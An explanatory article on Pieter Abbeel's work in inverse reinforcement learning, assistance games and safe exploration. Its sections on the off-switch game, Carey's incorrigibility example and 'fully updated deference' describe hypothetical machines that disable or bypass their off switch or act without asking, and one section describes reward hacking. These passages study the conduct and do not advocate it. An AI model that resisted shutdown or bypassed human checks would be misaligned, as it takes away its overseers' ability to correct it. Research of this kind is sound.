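# Pieter Abbeel: reward learning, safe reinforcement learning and warnings of extreme AI risk

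## Who is Pieter Abbeel, and how did he teach machines from demonstrations?

Pieter Abbeel (born 1977) is a Belgian-born computer scientist who works on robotics and machine learning. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and spent much of his early career studying how a machine can learn a task from a person who already does it well.

Abbeel grew up near Antwerp and studied electrical engineering at KU Leuven, where he finished his master's degree in 2000. At Stanford he became Andrew Ng's first doctoral student, and he completed a thesis on apprenticeship learning and robot control in 2008. He then moved to Berkeley, where he founded the Robot Learning Lab and, in 2016, became co-director of the university's wider AI group, the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab. Two of his doctoral students matter to his safety work. Chelsea Finn led the research on learning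 goals with neural networks described below, and John Schulman led the work on trust region policy optimization, which limits how far a system's behaviour can shift in one training step. Abbeel joined OpenAI in 2016. He left the next year and, with three of his students, founded Covariant, which builds AI for warehouse robots. Amazon hired Covariant's founders in 2024, and Abbeel now leads frontier model research at Amazon.

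Many researchers know him best for papers that made AI systems more capable. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE, 2015) gives a training algorithm a steadier estimate of whether an action turned out better than average. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML, 2017) finds starting weights that let a neural network learn a new task from a few examples. Domain randomization (2017) varies the colours, lighting and textures of a simulator so widely that a vision system trained there also works in the real world. Denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM, 2020) generate images by removing noise step by step. Decision Transformer (2021) treats control as predicting the next action in a sequence, given the total reward the user asks for.

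### The basic terms

Suppose a woman cycles to work every day. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose an action in each situation, such as turning left at the lights or getting off to walk when there is ice. Her reward function is a formula that defines her goal by scoring situations or actions. For example, it might subtract one point for every minute on the road and fifty for a near miss with a lorry. If she tried different routes for a few months and kept whatever scored best, that would be reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

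Suppose a colleague notices that she always takes the long way round by the canal, and concludes that she cares more about avoiding traffic than about saving time. The colleague is doing inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is pursuing it. This can be used for apprenticeship learning, which means learning to perform a task as well as an expert from the expert's demonstrations.

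### Matching an expert without knowing the goal

Engineers often write a reward function by hand, run the system, and adjust the numbers when they dislike the result. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) tried instead to learn the reward from an expert's demonstrations. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane position, pedestrians and more. Abbeel and Ng said they could easily demonstrate this trade-off but could not confidently write it down. Most methods at the time copied the expert's action in each state. Others followed the expert's path, which doesn't work on a highway because the traffic is different every time.

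Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies, with unknown weights. A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a situation, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of weights, the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

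A policy's total reward depends on how much of each feature it accumulates over a whole drive. Later moments count slightly less than earlier ones, so the method multiplies a feature t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The expected discounted totals, one per feature, are the policy's feature expectations, μ. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the policy's expected total reward is w · μ. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights, and the rest of the method relies on this fact.

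The expert's feature expectations come from averaging over recorded demonstrations. The algorithm then runs a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights (a vector of length at most 1) under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use those weights as the reward, find the best policy for it by reinforcement learning, compute the new policy's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

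Step 2 uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the expert's goal, choosing reward weights under which the expert scores well and all the earlier attempts score badly. When the loop stops, the expert can't beat every policy in the collection by more than ε under any weights. The designer can then test the policies and pick one, or the system can choose among them at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

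A learner that closely matches the expert's feature expectations gets nearly the same reward. The difference in reward is w · (μ_E − μ), where w is the true weight vector and μ_E and μ are the feature expectations of the expert and the learner. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most the length of w times the length of (μ_E − μ). Suppose there are two features, with expectations of (5, 1) for the expert and (4.9, 1.1) for the learner. Then μ_E − μ is (0.1, −0.1), which has length √0.02, or about 0.14. If w has length at most 1, the learner's reward falls short by at most about 0.14. The worst case is a w of about (0.71, −0.71), which gives the expert 2.83 and the learner 2.69. If the two weights are equal, the shortfall is zero. The learner doesn't need to know which weights the expert had in mind, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the true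 reward.

They also proved that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed depend on how many features there are, not how many states. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the loss grows in proportion to the misfit, so a small misfit causes only a small loss. The loss can be large if the designer leaves out an important feature, such as the presence of pedestrians, and extra demonstrations cannot make up for the omission.

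A learner that matches the expert also repeats the expert's mistakes. *A Multiplicative Weights Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* presents a later algorithm that still guarantees performance at least close to the expert's, runs much faster and can produce a substantially better policy than the expert's.

To test their algorithm, Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator in which the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can change lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The algorithm used 15 features, covering the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. It ran for 30 rounds, after which the two picked a policy by inspection. The collision figures below are roughly shares of driving time.

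| Style demonstrated | Collisions, human | Collisions, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
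| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

There was no true reward to score the result against, so success could only be judged qualitatively, by whether the learned driving looked like the demonstrated driving. It did in all five cases. The learned weights mostly make sense too, except in the last row, where the driver ignored other cars but the learned reward very slightly favours hitting them. The theory allows the learned reward to be a little wrong even when the behaviour is right. The algorithm also reproduced the driver who aimed at other cars as readily as the one who avoided them. The method can't distinguish good goals from bad ones, so whether it learns a good one depends on the demonstrator.

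### Demonstrations in place of risky exploration

The 2004 method assumes an accurate model of how the machine responds to its controls, which nobody has for a real helicopter. The leading algorithms of the time dealt with this by exploring, which meant deliberately steering the system into states they could not yet predict. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) pointed out that this means crashing on a helicopter and could mean an explosion in a chemical plant. Their own first crash happened when a human pilot explored the aircraft's limits by pushing the control sticks through their extremes, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

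Their alternative uses no deliberate exploration. A teacher demonstrates the task, and the system fits a model of the machine's dynamics to the recorded data. It computes the best policy for that model and tries it on the real machine. If the policy performs about as well as the teacher, the procedure ends. Otherwise the system adds the data from the failed attempt, refits the model and tries again.

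The proof assumes enough demonstrations to make the model accurate in the situations the teacher usually encounters, so the model correctly predicts how well the teacher's policy performs. The new policy is the best one available in the model, so its predicted performance is at least as good as the teacher's. If it does clearly worse in reality, the model must have been wrong about situations the new policy reached, and the failed attempt has collected data from those situations. Such failures can happen only a limited number of times before the model is good enough.

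The guarantee holds only if the reward is known and the system has either a finite number of states and actions, or dynamics that are linear in known features of the state and in the controls, with simple random noise. It also requires enough teacher trials. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten time steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and a tolerance of 1, the formula in the proof gives more than ten trillion trials. This worst-case figure is sufficient but may be far more than necessary, and in practice the helicopter team needed at most three rounds of the loop.

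Only part of the safety claim is proven. The theorem bounds how good the final policy is and how many attempts it takes to get there, but it does not show that the attempts along the way are harmless. Abbeel and Ng relied on experience for that. They had found that a policy designed to fly well tends to be gentler than one designed to explore, and none of the dozens they had flown had jerked the helicopter about as the pilot did before the crash.

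### Aerobatic helicopters

The hardest test of these ideas was flying radio-controlled model helicopters. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first autonomous flips and sideways rolls at low speed, along with two kinds of "funnel", a fast circle flown sideways with the nose or tail pointing at the centre. In one funnel, the helicopter held its position to within about 1.5 metres over twelve circuits, while expert pilots can keep that up for only one or two.

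The same paper reports that the team used the 2004 inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to look for weights for the reward's 24 features, but along the way it kept producing weights that were unsafe to fly. These intermediate guesses would do no harm in a simulator, but they could destroy a real helicopter. So the researchers kept the algorithm's basic idea but adjusted the weights by hand, comparing each flight with the pilot's and changing the weights of the features that differed most.

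By the time Abbeel, Coates and Ng published *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* in 2010, the team had changed what it took from the demonstrations. The pilot, Garett Oku according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the five best flights for the system to learn from.

One thing the algorithm had to estimate was the path the pilot had been trying to fly. No demonstration was perfect, but each had different errors, so the intended path could be estimated from all of them together. Simply averaging them would not work, because the pilot flew faster in some attempts than in others and because the average of several possible flights may be physically impossible. The algorithm instead treated each demonstration as a noisy copy of one hidden path, stretched or squeezed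 in time, and estimated the path and the changes in timing together.

The team also used the demonstrations to learn how the helicopter behaves during that manoeuvre. A general model, built from 20 minutes of ordinary flight data, could misjudge vertical acceleration during aerobatics by up to three times the acceleration due to gravity, largely because it left out the air that the helicopter stirs up. The team lined up the demonstrations in time so that they could learn corrections to the model for each moment of the manoeuvre.

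With this method the team could teach a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. The helicopter flew loops, continuous flips and rolls, stall turns, fast backward funnels and whole airshows that combined such manoeuvres. The benefit of the demonstrations was clearest in the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. The researchers had repeatedly failed to write a path for it by hand, but the learned path worked on the first flight. In one airshow the typical position error was 3.29 metres on the first attempt, and it fell to 1.75 metres after the system had learned from its own flights. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

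The team also made 25 landings with the engine off, which pilots call auto-rotation and use in an emergency, and none of them damaged the helicopter. In "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest manoeuvre, the helicopter flips over and over while spinning at about 320 degrees per second. The team built this manoeuvre from the pilot's demonstrations of in-place flips, without a demonstration of chaos itself.

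These flights are the best-known success of Abbeel's early work. They are clearly apprenticeship learning, but they are weaker evidence for inverse reinforcement learning. In the 2010 system, the researchers got a path and a model of the aircraft from the demonstrations, but they chose the reward themselves, penalising straying from the path. They found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked well.

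### One behaviour, many rewards

Recovering the reward itself was already known to be difficult. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and the set is large. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the same policies optimal.

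Those cases are harmless, but others are not. The cyclist on the canal path may dislike traffic, or hills, or she may want to pass a particular bakery. All three goals fit what her colleague has seen. If the canal path closes and she has to choose between a busy flat road and a quiet steep one, her choice will depend on which goal she has. The 2004 guarantee avoids this problem because it applies to the same task in the same surroundings, but the problem returns when the learned reward is used somewhere new. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect knowledge of the best behaviour is not enough to determine the reward. For one class of problems, they show that an observer can determine it by watching the same goal pursued in sufficiently different environments. Assistance games, a later model in which a machine helps a person whose goal only that person knows, start from the same uncertainty.

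*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008) offered a partial remedy by replacing the perfect expert with a probabilistic one. In the version that Abbeel's group later used, each possible course of action τ has a cost c(τ), which is reward with the sign reversed, and the expert follows it with probability exp(−c(τ))/Z. The probability of a course of action therefore falls exponentially as its cost rises. The learner looks for the cost function that makes the observed demonstrations most probable. This requires Z, the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over every possible course of action, which a computer can calculate for a small grid but not for a robot arm.

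Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z using samples from the robot's own policy. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the cost to make it lower for the demonstrations relative to the robot's current behavior and adjusting the policy to seek low cost. The policy updates yield samples from the regions that contribute most to Z. Because the method needs neither a known model of the robot nor hand-made features, a neural network can represent the cost.

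The team tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to slide a plate gently into a dish rack. It cracked a plate while learning with a cost function the researchers had written by hand, but succeeded every time with the learned one. In the other task, pouring almonds from one cup into another, guided cost learning succeeded in 84.7% of attempts, compared with 10% for an earlier method.

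The 84.7% success rate came from learning the cost function and the policy together for each new position of the cup. When the researchers kept the learned cost function and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues explained that on hard tasks the learned cost function fits the demonstrations only locally, and noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function. That is enough for pouring almonds into a cup. But Abbeel and Ng had wanted to learn the reward because the field regarded it as the most transferable description of a task, and the cost function learned for pouring did not transfer well.

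Later that year Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning was mathematically the same thing as a technique from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other: a generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real data. Let the demonstrations be the real data and the policy be the generator, and let q(τ) be the probability that the policy produces τ. If q(τ) can be computed, the discriminator can take the form

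D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), where p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z.

The only unknowns in it are the cost and Z. Training this discriminator to tell demonstrations from imitations gives the same cost updates as guided cost learning, and training the generator to fool it gives the same policy updates. The equivalence helps explain why learning a cost can beat copying actions directly. A model of limited capacity trained to cover everything the expert did will put some probability on behaviour in between, which the expert would never show. On a robot, small errors of this kind build up until it is far from anything in the demonstrations. Adversarial training sacrifices some variety to produce behaviour that looks like the expert's.

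*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the later stages of training a language model as the same kind of problem: the model chooses one piece of text after another, most tasks come with no reward, and developers have to learn a reward from human data before reinforcement learning can begin. For chat assistants, that data often consists of people's preferences between answers, whereas Abbeel and Ng used demonstrations by a driver or a pilot.

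## How can a machine serve people when its stated goal may be wrong?

A reward function can be wrong whether a machine learns it from people or an engineer writes it by hand. In 2016 and 2017, a group at Berkeley wrote three papers about machines that allow for this by being unsure what their goal is and treating what people do as evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, led all three papers. Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell co-wrote them, and Smitha Milli joined for the third, so the ideas are not Abbeel's alone.

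### A game in which only one player knows the goal

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward function and then giving that function to a robot. First, a robot that copied the goals of someone making her morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never stops to show the robot where the spare beans are.

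Their alternative is the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a robot act in the same environment. At each step both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a set of numbers θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it watches her. Because they share a reward, the robot can do well only by giving the person what she wants. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it, without the designer adding either as a separate goal.

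Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally while tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Even so, computing the best pair of strategies is very slow. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. More recently, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same two players play repeatedly.

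### Why an expert should sometimes teach

The 2016 paper uses an example about office supplies to argue for teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot initially treats every value as equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour would infer θ is somewhere below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers she has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

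Making one of each leads to a total of 51 over both turns, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). One of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, and the same comparison with two paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The group then tested teaching in a simulated grid navigation task. For the first half of each game, a demonstrator steered the robot, which used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward. For the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone. One kind of demonstrator, the expert, collected as much reward as possible. The other, the teacher, balanced reward against how closely its path matched the mix of features the robot should learn to seek. In one example, the expert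 went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little else, while the teacher visited both of the good areas.

The group ran the comparison on 500 random reward functions with 3 features and again with 10. Teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its mistakes, the error in its predicted behaviour and the error in its estimated reward. The differences were statistically significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). But the demonstrators were programs, so while the experiment supports the claim that people would do better to teach, it isn't evidence of whether they actually do.

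*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a robot can infer from even a flawless expert when the best actions for one goal are also among the best for another. Suppose the canal path is the cyclist's only good route if she dislikes traffic, but one of two equally good routes if she dislikes hills. If both goals are equally likely at first, seeing her take the canal path once raises the probability that her goal is to avoid traffic to only two thirds.

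*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, Abbeel and others, compares the assistance game with methods that first learn a reward and then optimise it. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that when a single policy handles both learning and acting, useful behaviour such as asking questions at the right moment can emerge without anyone programming it.

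### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Almost any fixed goal gives a machine some reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether making the machine uncertain about its goal could remove that reason.

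In their model, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three choices.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the off switch | E[U] |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait for a rational person to decide | E[max(U, 0)] |

In the last row, a rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the other two entries in the table, and strictly larger if the robot thinks both positive and negative values of U are possible.

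For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, the good action goes ahead with probability 0.6(1 − p) and the bad one with probability 0.4p, so waiting is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p. This beats acting only when p is below 0.4, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would wait only for someone who erred less than 5% of the time. If it were completely sure, any chance of human error would be a reason to disable the switch.

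Sometimes people would want that. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The result also depends on the robot treating a shutdown as information. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the robot's other two choices.

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less helpful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) relaxed the assumptions about people by modelling several kinds of limited rationality. They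 still found that a machine must be uncertain about the person's utility if it is to leave the off switch alone.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Engineers usually test a hand-written reward in one setting before using it in another. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat that reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

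As in Abbeel's 2004 work, the reward is a weighted sum of features. The designer has true weights w\* in mind and writes down proxy weights w̃ after thinking about a training environment M̃. The paper assumes that she is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true standards in that environment:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)]).

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a path ξ, and E is the average over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability for each possible w\*. Computing these probabilities exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written, so the group used approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy,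 and runs inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

Suppose a designer tests her robot only on dirt and grass, and it later encounters lava. The weight on lava made no difference in training, so she was equally likely to write the same proxy reward whether the true reward penalises lava or favours it. The robot can therefore infer that the proxy contains no information about lava.

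It still has to decide what to do. The paper's planner draws a set of plausible weights {wᵢ} and picks the path that does best in the worst case:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over wᵢ of wᵢ · φ(ξ).

If a shortcut across the lava is worth +8, +5 and −40 under three plausible rewards, and the long way round is worth +4 under all three, the planner compares the worst value for each route, −40 and +4, and goes the long way round. In preliminary tests, the group found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole path.

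In the main experiment, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. A robot that took the proxy literally touched lava in far more of its runs than one that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning. Both did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

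The method also reduced a simple form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its reward without doing what the designer intended. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but conflicting readings for some squares in the test. The literal robot headed for squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

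A planner this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, and the authors concede that it would avoid even an unexpected pot of gold. It also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. The authors expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a better use of the uncertainty than avoidance. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines them as separate pieces of evidence about the true reward.

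A robot can also learn preferences that its designer never stated. Abbeel co-wrote *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which observes that an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to break it. The paper's algorithm infers what people must have done to leave the room as it is, and it avoided the vase without being told to. It broke a vase far from the person's usual path, because that one would have stayed intact whether or not the person cared about it.

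### What if the machine's model is wrong?

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if a programmer makes a mistake. In its example, a safe action has a reward of 1 and a risky one has a reward of 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action yields either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.

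In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and those cases alone subtract 2.5 from the expected total. No instructions from the person can bring that total above zero. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates that carrying on is better. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can bypass the switch, it does, and the losses return.

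Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on as little of the system as possible. He recommends a small module that programmers can verify, and a machine that has no incentive to remove it. His argument is a serious objection to relying on the machine's uncertainty alone, since people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong. It is a weaker objection to assistance games in general, and Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

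A related objection, called "fully updated deference", comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the best-known pessimists about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander explained it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Besides acting or deferring, a machine that is unsure what people want can resist shutdown, learn about people until there is nothing more to learn, and then act on its final estimate. In the example with +10 and −10, a machine that could find out the sign of U for itself would expect to get 6, while waiting for a fallible person is worth 6 − 10p. It would therefore have a reason to disable the switch before learning the answer. The 2016 paper had already named this possibility as a limitation, since the person's decision is the only source of information in its model.

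If the final estimate is right, this does people no harm. The danger is that the machine learns everything it can and is still wrong. Russell replied that this can happen only if the machine's starting set of possible goals excludes the true one. He argued that if the set includes a goal close enough to the true one to give people 99.9% of the benefit, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. He added that a machine unsure whether even watching and waiting is harmless would have reason to ask permission for that too. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would end up far from human values. He also said that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that people never need to correct, which is different from one they can correct.

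Alexander thinks the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that no further evidence would correct. That seems right, and it makes the objection similar to Carey's. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction only on the points it is uncertain about. Russell's reply is strong if designers can start with a broad enough set of possible goals, but nobody has shown how to do that for a general-purpose system. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into a neural network. Russell accepted the difficulty only for systems based on deep learning, but those now include nearly all of the most capable systems.

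### What if the person knows less than the machine?

Garber and colleagues kept the perfectly rational person and the correct probabilities, but let each side see things the other can't. In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

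| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can base her decision only on her version. On 1.0 running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The expected value is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code, which raises the expected value to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. So a well-meaning assistant has a reason to act without asking, even when the person is rational. Garber and colleagues found that some obvious remedies can make matters worse. In some cases, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often.

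Their paper also offers the best reply, which is that the person can safely make every decision if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen. Here it only has to say whether the code is old or new. She then runs the code in exactly the two cases where it works, and the expected value rises to 2. This is reassuring for deleting files, but much less so for a machine that has read millions of documents. Nobody could take in everything that machine has seen, and the paper shows that limited communication sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

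### Working with real people

All these models need an account of how people behave, and assuming that people behave ideally is a poor one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which Abbeel and Dragan also co-wrote, tested this assumption in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points, without getting in each other's way.

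One common way to train a game-playing system is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as Go, because an opponent's mistake can only help. But in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if one was counting on the other to play perfectly. The team compared self-play with training alongside a simple model of a human player. They built the model to imitate people in recorded games, about 16 for each of five kitchens, and kept back some of the data to build a separate simulated human for testing.

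The self-play systems scored very well with themselves but drastically worse with the simulated human, with whom they struggled to match a system that merely imitated people. Systems trained with the human model did much better. With real people the pattern was the same but weaker. The system trained with the human model did better in most kitchens, but the difference was statistically significant in only some of them. A crude model of people therefore seems better than assuming an ideal partner, but a planning algorithm that relied too heavily on the same crude model often got stuck, and did well only when it had an exact model of its partner. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found a similar problem in a simpler setting, where an assistant that didn't account for the person still learning what she liked could be worse than no assistant.

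Other researchers have since improved on these results. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a system trained with partners who followed many conventions played with 25 people and, in one kitchen, scored higher on average than an expert human partner. But in *Overcooked*, unlike in an assistance game, the system is given an exact definition of success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook with tomatoes. A system trained with a variety of partners did not adapt to this preference and put onions in the tomato soup, which made it worthless.

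## How can a learning system be kept within limits and corrected by people?

A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and some can't be undone. In his early work, Abbeel replaced risky exploration with demonstrations. In his later work, mostly with students at Berkeley, the system explores, but either the algorithm limits the harm it may do or people judge its behaviour as it learns.

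### Exploring without getting stuck

A rover on Mars can drive down a slope too steep to climb back up. Standard exploration algorithms don't account for this, because they are based on the assumption that a system can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that most physical machines would break before they had explored much with these algorithms. They defined safe exploration as keeping, with high probability, the ability to return.

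Suppose someone may recall the rover at any moment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then bring the rover back to its starting point with probability at least δ. The rover must be able to choose that return policy using only the information it has. If a valley has two exits and the rover can't determine which one is a trap, entering the valley is unsafe even though a way home exists.

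Planning with average probabilities is also dangerous. Say a slope is equally likely to be climbable or not. A planner that uses the average treats each attempt as a separate coin toss, so it predicts success within a few tries. But if the slope is too steep, every attempt will fail.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to check but rejects some safe policies. Their planner uses average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In the terrain tests, a move that succeeds with probability p carries a penalty of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a slope that is 50% likely to be climbable and about 0.02 for one that is 99% likely to be. The planner first finds the best way home from every state, which gives a lower bound on the chance of returning.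 It then looks for the policy that explores most while keeping that bound at δ or above, and it plans again after each step.

The two tested it in simulation on real height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, and each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table gives the fall in entropy, which is how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain.

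| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. Among the cautious rovers, those that accepted more risk explored more. A rover that required a 0.98 chance of return but calculated that chance from plain averages did as badly as the unrestricted one.

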